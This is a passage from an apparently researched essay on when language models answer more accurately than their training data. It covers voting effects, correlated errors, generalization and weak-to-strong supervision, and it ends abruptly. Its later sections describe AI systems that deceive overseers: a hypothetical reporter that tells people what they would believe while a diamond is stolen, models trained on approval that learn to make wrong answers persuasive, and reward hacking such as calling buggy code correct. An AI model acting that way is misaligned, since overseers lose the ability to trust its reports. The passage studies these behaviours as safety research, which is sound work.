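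Most of the gain came from a few positions. In games by the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players mostly make reasonable moves but sometimes blunder, each in different ways. The vote removes the blunders, but even at the low temperature, the model chose Stockfish's preferred move only 30% of the time, up from 23%.

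The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not play above that rating. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. Their measurements support this, since players' moves in the same position varied less in the 1500 data than in the other two datasets. But they compared only three datasets, and they measured only positions that came up often, which leaves out most of the middle of the game.

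### Experts who write about what they know

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used simulated experts to write about a fictional world, so that a model couldn't have learned the facts in pretraining. In one experiment, each expert was right about only 20% of the facts and had randomly chosen false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered over 80% of questions correctly. When there are many possible answers, the right one only has to be more common than any single wrong one. If 20 experts give the right answer and the other 80 are spread over dozens of wrong ones, the right answer is still the most common.

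Voting of this kind fails when non-experts share a misconception, but a model can still do well if the people who know the answer write more about it. Suppose 10% of people are lawyers who know a point of law and the other 90% all make the same mistake. If each lawyer writes 20 times as much about it as each layperson, 69% of the statements in the training text are right. The lawyers need to write more than nine times as much to outweigh everyone else. For two sources a and b, the paper proves that a model can beat both only if

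$$\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g_a(x) - g_b(x))\bigr] > 0$$

Here r is a source's accuracy on question x, and g is the probability that a text about x comes from that source. In words, each source has to write relatively more about the questions it answers more accurately. In the experiments, the model came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own subjects.

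A model can also combine facts when no single expert knew all of them, as when one source gives the writer of an anthem and another gives that person's birthplace. This was much harder for a model with a billion parameters, which had learned nearly all the separate facts but answered only 34% of the combined questions correctly. A simple shortcut based on which words occur together got 20%. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, it got over 60%.

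In all these cases, the data already contained the information needed, even though the model's answer to a combined question may be new. The model brought together facts scattered across many sources and left out much of the noise.

### Learning from outcomes

Suppose 1,000 scans show a certain faint mark. Radiologists call the mark harmless in 950 cases, but 300 of the patients turn out to have cancer. A system that learns from the radiologists' opinions will give a new scan with this mark a 5% chance of showing cancer. A system that learns from what happened to the patients will give it a 30% chance. Both could use the same log loss and predict their training data equally well, but only the second learns how often patients with this mark have cancer.

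Patients' outcomes add information that the radiologists lacked, even collectively. AlphaFold had the same advantage because it learned from structures that laboratories had measured rather than from biochemists' guesses. Random measurement errors tend to cancel, like independent errors in opinions, but an instrument that always reads too high introduces an error that doesn't cancel, as a shared misconception does.

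Outcomes can also mislead when people choose which cases to measure. Suppose 1,000 patients have the same mark on their scans, but doctors biopsy only the 50 whose scans look suspicious, and 40 of those have cancer. A system trained on the biopsies will learn that the mark means an 80% chance of cancer. Even if every biopsy result is correct, the system will be badly overconfident about the other 950 patients, because their outcomes aren't in the data.

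Language models learn from measured outcomes as well as opinions. Their pretraining text includes life tables, election results and reports of experiments, along with people's views about health, politics and science. The training loss scores predictions of measured numbers and popular beliefs in the same way. A model's accuracy on a subject therefore depends partly on how much of the writing about it is based on things people have checked.

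### Trying things out

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. Zhang and colleagues write in their history of computer chess that it far surpassed earlier champion programs such as Stockfish. AlphaZero didn't need to copy good human games, because the rules of chess determine who has won. Language models get similar feedback from verifiable rewards, the automatic checks described earlier.

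If a model solves a certain kind of problem in 2% of its attempts, it has a 98% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts. A vote among the attempts would usually miss the few successes if many of the failures gave the same answer. A checker can pick out the successes, and training then makes similar attempts more likely.

The new information is the checker's verdict on each attempt. For a pass rate p, a verdict carries on average

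$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. At a pass rate of 50% this is one bit, at 2% it is 0.14 bits, and at zero it is nothing. In mathematics the verdict follows from the axioms, so it adds no new fact about the world, but it may still be something that no person had ever worked out or written down.

A model that never succeeds learns nothing from the checker, so human examples remain useful for getting it started. The examples needn't be the best available. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that recordings of imperfect experts are cheaper and easier to obtain, and proposes a method for learning from these recordings and then surpassing the experts. The checker is harder to do without. If it accepts some wrong answers, training will make those more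 likely too, as it did with the models that learned to call buggy code correct.

### Falsehoods that people repeat

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) define an imitative falsehood as a false answer that is likely given the model's training text. They wrote 817 questions that some people get wrong, on subjects such as health, law and superstition. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, avoided false statements on 58% of the questions. A person with internet access did so on 94%.

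Larger models tended to do worse on the test. When Lin and colleagues asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. The larger model was better at predicting what people write, including their superstitions. The comparison has two weaknesses. The test counts an uninformative answer as truthful, which raises small models' scores, and the researchers had dropped questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right. But the trend also appeared in another family of models, and in a version of the test where models chose between supplied answers.

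The trend has since reversed. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, an update from the benchmark's creators, reports that the most capable models now tend to score highest. The strongest model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance. Base models also seem to improve with size now, but they do much worse than chat models of similar general ability, so much of the improvement probably comes from post-training. This would be expected if the pretraining text contains both myths and their refutations, and post-training makes models more likely to answer with the refutations.

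A high score on this test calls for some caution, because a model could gain from cues in the wording of the answers without knowing anything about the myths the test covers. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as their length and the number of negative words. It picked out the true answers with 69% accuracy without seeing the questions. Negation was the most useful feature, since the true answer to a question about a myth is often that something doesn't happen.

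Results on other myths differ by subject. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) compared people with language models, including GPT-4, on 28 statements about autism. The models were wrong 44.8% of the time and the people 36.2%. The models did better on widely debunked claims, such as that screen use causes autism, but worse on claims about autistic people's feelings and social abilities. About a fifth of the participants were close to someone autistic, and the paper suggests they had learned things from experience that are hard to learn from text. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) reports the opposite result for popular psychology, where psychologists have published many refutations. Neither study measured how much refuting text the models saw, but the pattern is what we would expect from the example of the lawyers.

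### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Asking several models from different companies may not expose a falsehood that one of them has absorbed, because they may all have learned from much the same text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

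Some of this agreement may have causes other than shared training. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so two people who had never met would also agree more than a third of the time when both were wrong. Mistakes in the answer key also raise agreement, because two models that both give the correct answer are both marked wrong. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even when they come from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this, since they make up a larger share of an accurate model's apparent errors.

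Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found something similar in newer models. They had language models judge which of two responses to a prompt was better, then compared the verdicts with reference labels. If n judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, the number of independent judges carrying the same amount of information is about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

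Five small open models, each used with two styles of prompt, served as ten judges. Their errors had a correlation (ρ) of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Individually they were right about 92% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 93% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right 98% of the time. These were judgements of quality, and the correlation on factual questions may differ.

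Independent errors help only if the judges are accurate enough. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, adding five weaker open models to six frontier models raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of this mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the three frontier models from different companies.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, which the paper takes to mean that the group collectively "knows" the answer. That seems too generous, because if the questions have four options each, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right about as often.

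Agreement between models is some evidence that their answer is correct, and how much depends on the models and the task. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that agreement across models can pick out correct answers better than a separate model trained to score reasoning steps, if the models' errors are sufficiently independent. A tester needs questions with known answers to check that independence. Disagreement is easier to interpret, because when two models give incompatible answers, at least one must be wrong.

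### What would predict a confident error?

To predict where a language model will be confident, we would need to know how the training texts about a question divide between the possible answers. A survey of people's beliefs wouldn't be enough, because some people write far more than others. To predict where the confidence is misplaced, we would also need to know why the texts agree. A hundred authors who each measured something can write the same statement as a hundred who copied one textbook, but only the first group's errors are likely to cancel out.

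The history of the data also matters for outcomes and rewards. One would need to know which outcomes nobody measured, whether the instruments had a consistent bias, and which wrong answers the graders or automatic checks accepted during post-training. Most developers of leading models don't publish nearly this much detail about their data.

Even complete data might not be enough. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied two families of models whose developers release all their training data and many intermediate versions. The researchers showed each version some obviously true and obviously false claims with correct labels, then asked it about surprising truths and common misconceptions. As training went on, the models switched back and forth between judging claims by what was true and by what sounded true. On an arithmetic test with a misleading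 pattern, one model's accuracy went from 81% to 0% and back to 82% during a stretch of training about 2% as long as all its training up to then.

The training texts came in random order, so the mix of data was the same throughout, and the model's scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and superficial ways of answering compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the most recent batch of text can determine which prevails. If so, a description of the data could show which questions are risky, but not what a particular version of the model will answer. For an open question that no text answers, the data contains no answer frequencies to look up.

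## Why would accuracy carry over from checked questions to unchecked ones?

To judge a system's answer to an open question, a user can look at how well the system did on other questions. Suppose a tester draws n questions at random from some source, and the developers used none of them to build or choose the system. Let p be the system's accuracy on all questions from that source, and p̂ the share it gets right in the test. A standard theorem, Hoeffding's inequality, limits the chance that the two differ by ε or more:

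$$P\bigl(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon\bigr) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

With 1,000 questions, the right-hand side falls to 5% at ε = 0.043. If the system gets 800 of them right, its accuracy is between 75.7% and 84.3%, with 95% confidence. The tester doesn't need to know how the system works, and the subject of the questions doesn't matter.

Smaller tests have much wider margins, with 13.6 points for 100 questions and 43 points for ten, the size of a First Proof batch. Someone who relies only on confident answers should calculate the margin from the number of those answers. If 200 of the 1,000 answers have a confidence above 90%, their margin is 9.6 points.

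The inequality applies only to questions from the same source. Most sources mix several kinds of question, and overall accuracy depends on the mix:

$$A = \sum_g w_g\, a_g$$

Here w_g is the share of questions of kind g, and a_g is the system's accuracy on them. If a system is right on 95% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones, it scores 86% on a test in which 80% of the questions are easy. For a user who asks 80% hard questions, it is right 59% of the time. A tester who knows both accuracies can calculate the 59% in advance. But if a kind of question never appears in the test, the system's accuracy on it could be anything from 0% to 100%. Open conjectures are questions of this kind, so we need a reason to think that what the system learned elsewhere also holds for them before we can expect it to be accurate on them.

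### Why networks get anything new right

The classical explanation of successful learning was that if a type of model is too rigid to fit arbitrary data, a good fit is a sign that it has found a real pattern. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that this can't explain the success of neural networks. They trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and ships, then replaced the labels with random ones and trained the networks again.

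A network called Inception, with about 1.65 million adjustable numbers, learned every training label, both when the labels were true and when they were random. On new photographs it was right 85.75% of the time after training on the true labels and 9.78% after training on the random ones, which is no better than guessing. Inception could therefore memorise noise, yet it still did well on new photographs when the training labels followed a real pattern. A plainer network also learned all the true labels but was right on only 52% of new photographs. Both networks fit the same true labels perfectly, so they must have differed in how they extended what they had learned to new photographs.

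Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, attributes such differences to soft inductive biases, tendencies to favour some fits over others without ruling any out. His main example is a flexible polynomial with a penalty that grows with the power of x:

$$\text{Loss} = \text{misfit} + \sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1$$

Suppose some quantity measures 1 at times 0, 1 and 2. The line y = 1 and the curve y = 1 + x(x − 1)(x − 2) both fit perfectly, but at time 3 the line predicts 1 and the curve predicts 7. With γ = 2, the line's penalty is 1 and the curve's is 53, so the method selects the line. If the measurements had gone up and down, the method would have selected a curve despite its larger penalty.

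The same idea gives a limit on error that doesn't require a separate test. If a description of b bits is enough to specify the trained model, in a code that someone fixed before seeing the data, then with probability at least 1 − δ

$$\text{error on new cases} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{b \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Take 50,000 training photographs, no training errors and δ = 0.05:

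| What the bits describe | Bits | Limit on error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of Inception's numbers, at 32 bits each | 52.8 million | 1,913% |
| 50,000 random labels in ten classes | 166,000 | 107% |
| A network that compresses to 2,000 bits | 2,000 | 12% |

The first two limits are useless, since no error rate exceeds 100%. But the calculation separates memorising from learning, because nothing much shorter than a list of random labels can reproduce it. The figure of 2,000 bits is invented for the example. Wilson cites a real network that has millions of adjustable numbers and a proven upper limit of 16.6% on its CIFAR-10 error.

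It is less clear why networks favour compressible fits when nobody adds a penalty. One suggestion is that far more settings of a large network produce simple fits than complicated ones. In an experiment that Wilson cites, researchers drew settings at random until one fitted the data, and the resulting network was competitive with normally trained ones.

### What any learning method has to assume

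Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, think that such accounts leave a gap. The classical theory had a theorem connecting the rigidity of a whole class of models to success on new cases, but they know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single model. They suspect that calling a model "simple" presents an assumption as a principle. A model's simplicity also depends on how one describes it. For example, the curves y = sin(αx) are simple in having only one adjustable number, α, but there are arbitrarily large sets of points that they can divide into two groups in every possible way, given the right α for each division.

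Wilson's limit is still a valid theorem for any code fixed in advance. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that it is useful only if the models that fit the data happen to be short in that code. If a short description fits the photographs seen so far, the theorem implies that it will probably fit more photographs from the same source. It doesn't explain why short descriptions fit photographs in the first place.

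Without an assumption about the world, mathematics can't explain why accuracy would carry over from checked questions to unchecked ones. The no-free-lunch theorems make this precise, and *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose you have tried six kinds and none was tasty. There are four possibilities for the other two: both are tasty, only the first is, only the second is, or neither is. Whatever a learning method predicts, it will be right about both kinds in one case, about one kind in two cases, and about neither in one case. Its average accuracy across the four cases is therefore 50%, whether it predicts that the remaining kinds will be like the first six or that they will be tasty.

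This average gives equal weight to every way the world could be. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) object in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that nearly all of these ways are patternless. The chance that a random string of bits can be shortened by k bits or more is at most 2^(1−k), so fewer than one string in 500,000 can be shortened by even 20 bits. Real data can usually be shortened much further. Goldblum and colleagues turned tables about subjects such as airline delays into images, and networks designed for photographs still learned from them to predict new cases.

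So networks seem to learn well because the problems people give them have the kind of structure that networks are biased towards. But people have confirmed this only on problems whose answers they could check, and the answers to the remaining questions may not follow the same pattern. In the polynomial example, the flat line is the sensible prediction for time 3, but it's badly wrong if the quantity follows the curve.

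### When the easiest pattern is a shortcut

A preference for simple patterns can also produce confident errors, through what researchers call shortcut learning. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examines networks that appeared to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The images of ill and healthy patients came largely from different sources. The networks relied partly on signs of an image's source, such as text markers at its edge, and did much worse on images from new hospitals.

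Suppose 900 of 1,000 scans from hospital A show the disease, but only 100 of 1,000 from hospital B. A classifier that uses only the hospital's marker on each scan, answering "ill" for A and "healthy" for B, is right 90% of the time. If it gives every answer 90% confidence, it is also perfectly calibrated. A random test on more scans from the two hospitals would confirm both its accuracy and its calibration. Then a third hospital, which uses A's style of marker, adopts the classifier. If 20% of its patients are ill, the classifier calls every patient there ill and is right 20% of the time, still at 90% confidence. This doesn't contradict Hoeffding's inequality, which applies only when the new scans come from the same source as the tested ones.

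Two classifiers could each be right 90% of the time on the ordinary test, which uses cases from hospitals A and B, even though only one of them examines the lungs. At a third hospital, one could be right 90% of the time and the other 20%. This is an example of underspecification, in which the training data and the test don't determine which of several equally successful models the developer gets (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*).

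A tester who suspected the marker could tell the classifiers apart before anyone used them. The original 2,000 scans include 100 healthy patients from A and 100 ill patients from B. The first classifier gets all 200 of these wrong, while the second should get about 180 right if its errors are evenly spread. But the tester has to think of the marker first, and it is much harder to list the shortcuts a model might have learned when the question is an open mathematical conjecture or a long legal argument.

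### Training on easy questions, testing on hard ones

Experiments can partly show how far learning carries over to harder questions. Researchers can withhold the answers to hard questions during training, then use them to grade the system's answers.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, did this with four sets of questions, covering school and college science, general knowledge and school maths. They measured difficulty in several ways, including school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. In the main experiments, they gave the model Llama-2-70b eight or ten solved examples and then tested it on hard questions. The examples were either easy or hard. Their measure compares the gain from easy examples with the gain from hard ones:

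$$\text{supervision gap recovered} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{none}}{\text{hard} - \text{none}}$$

If a model gets 50% of the hard questions right with no examples, 58% with easy examples and 60% with hard ones, the easy examples have recovered 80% of the gap between no examples and hard ones. The actual figures were between 70% and 100%, and on the science questions easy examples worked as well as hard ones. Results were similar for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

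Ten examples can't teach a model college physics. Hase and colleagues conclude that the examples bring out knowledge the model learned in pretraining, and that this works about equally well at every level of difficulty. The examples did more than show the format, because trivial questions in the same format gave different results.

Larger jumps in difficulty worked less well. For college science questions, the share of the gap recovered was 74% with examples from eighth grade (about age 13) and 57% with examples from third grade (about age 8). This share is also a poor measure of reliability, because a model can recover the whole gap and still get 40% of the hard questions wrong. Accuracy fell with difficulty on every measure the researchers used.

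Easy examples sometimes worked better because people label them more accurately. On the college questions, once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, the model did better with the easy examples. In hard domains, where even experts make many mistakes, a developer may therefore do better with a small set of questions whose answers are certain than with a set that resembles the target but has doubtful answers.

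### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from OpenAI, looked at the case in which the supervisor makes mistakes. They had in mind a future in which people train systems more capable than themselves, and they used a small model in place of the people. They first trained the small model on correct answers. It then labelled new questions, and the researchers trained a large model on those labels, errors included. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do. The excerpted formula in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives their measure, performance gap recovered, as

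$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70%, and the large model trained on correct answers 80%, the student has recovered half of the 20-point gap between the supervisor and the large model. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would also be right 60% of the time, so it would recover none of the gap.

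Burns and colleagues tried this on 22 sets of language questions, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which of several chatbot replies people would prefer:

| Task | Gap recovered by plain training | Effect of the best simple remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language questions | About 25% with the smallest supervisor and largest student, often above 50% for large students | Nearly 80% in the first of these cases |
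| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when the two models were close in size | Better results, especially for large students |
| Preferred chatbot replies | About 10%, rarely above 20% | Another 10 to 20 points |

The students nearly always beat their supervisors, but the margin varied a lot by task, and so did the effect of student size. Larger students recovered more of the gap on language questions and less of it on chess puzzles. Someone who had seen only the language results would have predicted the wrong trend for chess.

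A student can be more accurate than its supervisor. Suppose the supervisor answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 60 right. The student gives the same answer on 54 of those 60 and on 24 of the other 40. It disagrees with 16 of the supervisor's errors, so it is right 54 + 16 = 70 times, even though it agrees with the supervisor on 78 questions. Burns and colleagues likewise found that students agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, which means they had copied some of its errors, though larger students copied fewer. A plausible reason is that a small model's mistakes don't follow any pattern that a large model can easily learn, so the correct answers are easier to learn from limited data.

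The remedy for language questions encourages the student to trust itself. The training loss has a second term, which treats the student's own current answer as if it were correct:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

CE is the log loss from pretraining. The student's probabilities are f, the supervisor's are f_w, and f̂ is the student's answer rounded to a definite yes or no. The weight α sets how much the student's answer counts. Giving weight to the student's answer helped because the student was usually right when it disagreed with the supervisor. But the second term rewards certainty even when the answer is wrong, so it can raise accuracy without improving calibration. I expect it to make a student overconfident on questions where its first answer is wrong.

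One of the other two remedies was to train a chain of models of increasing size, each labelling the training data for the next. This helped with chess. The other was to train the student first on the text of the chatbot replies, without the human preferences. None of the remedies worked on all three tasks.

When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose during training and then fell as it began to learn the supervisor's errors. On language questions, stopping training at the peak recovered another 15 points of the gap. But finding the peak requires the correct answers, which the developer wouldn't have in a hard domain.

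### How much of the gap was there to recover?

Hase and colleagues criticise using the weak supervisor's accuracy as the baseline for measuring improvement. In their experiments, a large model with no training examples often did much better than a trained small model. Suppose a small supervisor is right 60% of the time, and a large model is right 75% of the time before any supervision, 76% after training on the supervisor's labels, and 80% after training on correct labels. Burns and colleagues would calculate that the supervisor's labels recovered 80% of the gap, because they measure from the supervisor's 60%, but the figure falls to 20% if the baseline is the large model's initial 75%, as Hase and colleagues prefer.

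Burns and colleagues list two other reasons why their results may be too optimistic. Pretraining text contains a lot of human writing, so a large model is probably much better at imitating people's mistakes than a small model's. The text also probably included questions like those in the tests, with answers, so the student may have needed little supervision to answer them. They found some evidence against the second worry, though only for images. Newer vision models pretrained without labels did significantly better than the old image classifier that supervised them.

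Later work has mostly accepted the basic result and studied its limits. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students with weak supervisors still do worse than models trained on correct answers. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) gives a theoretical reason. In its framework, the student starts with its own errors and learns from labels with different errors, and combining the two doesn't generally give correct estimates, even with unlimited data. For example, if the student's estimates are 3 units too high and the supervisor's are 1 unit too high, any weighted average of them is between 1 and 3 units too high. Errors in opposite directions could cancel, but the developer would need to know the right weights. The paper proposes a method with better theoretical properties but describes it as impractical.

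Another approach is to train the student on only some of the teacher's answers. *SwS* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems with answers from a generally weaker teacher, after removing the problems on which student and teacher consistently disagreed. The student improved further. This filter removes many of the teacher's mistakes, but it can't remove those the student shares. It also discards the problems from which the student could learn the most, those that the teacher gets right and the student always gets wrong.

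*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* scores whether a model knows the answer to a question, and harder problems get lower scores. A filter that keeps high-scoring questions would therefore keep mostly the easier ones. This can make the training labels more accurate while making the training questions less like the hard questions that people want answered.

### From tasks with a checker to tasks without one

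Developers now do much of their post-training with verifiable rewards, on maths and code that a program can mark. They hope the benefits extend to work no program can mark, such as legal analysis or choosing a research direction.

Gains in accuracy may not carry over far. In training runs by Damani and colleagues, the ordinary reward for right answers made a model much more accurate on questions like those in training, but hardly more accurate on six other sets. The Brier penalty had more effect on those sets, roughly halving the calibration error. The runs used one small model, and a program could mark the other sets too. The gains might carry over better in a larger model with more varied training.

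A test on tasks that have no checker needs human judges, and their ratings may rise because the system has learned to give more persuasive answers. Tasks that somebody can check later, such as the open conjectures in geometric analysis, avoid this problem. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's judgements of which conjectures were more tractable carried over to some extent, but its estimate of how often it would succeed did not.

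Accuracy can carry over because the rules of logic are the same for solved and unsolved problems, so a model that has learned to check a step of a proof can use that skill on both. Rules of thumb about strategy carry over less dependably, because textbook authors choose problems on which the usual strategies succeed.

### The hard questions had known answers

All the experiments on easy-to-hard and weak-to-strong learning used hard questions with known answers, because the researchers needed the answers to mark the results. This is a weakness, because people had already managed to answer these questions, and the answers, or similar ones, may be in the pretraining text. Hase and colleagues could not rule out that their models had seen the test questions. They also warn that their results may not extend to unsolved scientific questions, which people cannot reliably label correctly with any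 amount of effort.

Known answers can also influence the choice of method. Burns and colleagues checked their results against the correct answers many times while developing their remedies, though they guarded against this influence by setting aside their largest model and about half the language tasks until later. A developer working on questions without answers couldn't make those checks, and might choose a worse remedy or fail to notice that none of them worked.

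I think the experiments are still informative. If learning had failed to carry over from high-school questions to college ones, there would be little reason to expect it to reach open problems. The experiments also show how performance changes as the examples get further from the test questions. For instance, it fell from 74% to 57% when the examples came from third grade instead of eighth. Extending such a trend beyond the tested range assumes that nothing important changes once humans no longer know the answers, and even within that range the chess and language results went in opposite directions.

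When questions take a lot of work to check, experts can still measure accuracy more directly by checking a random sample. If they drew 100 of OpenAI's 372 families of manuscripts at random and checked the main result of each, they would know, with 95% confidence, the share of correct main results to within 13.6 percentage points. They wouldn't need a theory of why the model generalises, because the sample would come from the results in question. But they would have to finish checking every result they drew, including the badly written ones, because replacing those with more readable ones would measure only the accuracy of readable proofs.

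## Could a system work out the right answer and report a different one?

The explanations so far assume that a system able to work out the right answer will also give it. But when people score a model's answers in training, a false answer they believe gets the same score as a true one. A system might therefore use a fact to make its predictions and still give a false answer when asked about it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with an imaginary vault.

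### The diamond and the camera

A learned system guards a diamond by controlling machinery that its owner doesn't understand. One part, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far to predict what the camera would show after a possible series of actions. The system then carries out the actions whose predicted footage people would rate highest. Some actions would stop a thief, but others would let the thief take the diamond and leave a photograph of it in front of the camera. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after this theft, the predictor has to keep track of the photograph in some form.

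The owner would like to ask whether the diamond is still there. Developers therefore add a reporter, a further part of the network that takes the predictor's internal state and answers questions in words. They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure what happened, and hope that it will also answer correctly in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues point out that this training could produce either of two reporters:

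- The direct translator converts the predictor's own information into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether that is inside the vault.
- The human simulator works out what a person who saw the footage and the actions would believe, and reports that.

Suppose people label 1,000 simple cases and get every one right. Both reporters match all 1,000 labels, so they have the same training loss. If people mislabel ten cases, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistakes and matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 990.

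Now suppose the system can either lock the vault or use the photograph. Locking the vault keeps the diamond safe 95% of the time, and the camera shows the loss when the lock fails. Using the photograph always loses the diamond but fools a viewer 99% of the time.

| Plan | Diamond is safe | Direct translator answers "safe" | Human simulator answers "safe" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lock the vault | 95% | 95% | 95% |
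| Use the photograph | 0% | 0% | 99% |

A system that picks the plan most likely to get the answer "safe" will lock the vault if its reporter is the direct translator and use the photograph if its reporter is the human simulator. The human simulator may be wrong about very few of the possible plans, but a search for plans that look good will find those few. Further tests on simple cases wouldn't reveal these errors, because both reporters would pass.

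The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one way to tell the reporters apart. If the footage is the same whether the diamond is safe or stolen, the human simulator has to give the same answer in both cases, but the direct translator doesn't. Developers could reward a reporter for giving different answers when the footage is the same. But a reporter could also earn this reward by responding to some other hidden fact, such as whether the thief wore gloves.

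The vault example doesn't show that real systems behave like the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works even in the worst case, so they reject a method if they find one plausible way it could fail. They leave open which reporter would actually result from training.

### Would honesty carry over?

Christiano had proposed an experiment on this earlier in the year, in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021). Researchers would take a language model that predicts both English and French text and train it to answer English questions about French grammar and the meanings of French words. They would then ask it about tone, such as whether a writer is angry or sad, and have bilingual people mark the answers.

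The model already uses tone to predict French text, so if it answered badly, it would probably be failing to report what it had picked up. In the experiments on easy and hard questions, by contrast, a model might fail because it couldn't work out the hard answers. Christiano wanted only three to five categories of question because he thought the real problem involves only a few large jumps. People answer some questions quickly and others with careful thought. On harder ones even careful people make mistakes that a very thorough analysis can catch, and on the hardest they never find the answer. We would learn less about that last jump from testing a model that had been trained on a thousand similar categories.

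He guessed that training on grammar and word meanings alone wouldn't be enough, and suggested also rewarding plausible answers about tone. Someone who knows no French can still see that "*en colère* means 'angry'" doesn't answer "Is the writer angry or sad?" Rewarding plausibility would remove answers like this and leave the true ones and the convincing false ones. Telling the truth might then be the easiest policy to learn, since the model already has to tell the truth about grammar and word meanings.

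Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%, but he was unsure how much it would show. Pretraining text contains many honest explanations of French and few convincing false ones, so a model might easily give honest explanations of French but not of a subject that no human understands. He suggested testing a program that plays the video game StarCraft and explains its play, with no text about StarCraft in its pretraining data. He also doubted that the difference between grammar and tone is much like the difference between questions people can answer and questions they can't.

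### When people reward a convincing answer

Suppose a share a of a model's answers are right, and people approve a share r of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones. The model's overall approval rate is

$$\text{approval} = a\,r + (1-a)\,f$$

Suppose a model answers 50% of questions correctly, and people approve 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. They then approve 60% of its answers overall. The model could raise this to 70% by answering 75% of the questions correctly. It could also reach 70% without becoming more accurate, by making its wrong answers persuasive enough that people approve 60% of them instead of 40%. Training on approval rewards both changes equally, and on hard questions persuasion may be easier to learn.

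Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for this effect in an early experiment, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a model to score well with a second model that imitates human ratings. The researchers used it on two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and one that wrote programs. They tried two rewards for the question-answering model, one based on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. They rewarded the programming model when its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

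People then judged the models' output on 250 questions per task, from before and after this training. They had three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. The models were hardly more accurate after training, but people approved their output more often and judged it less well:

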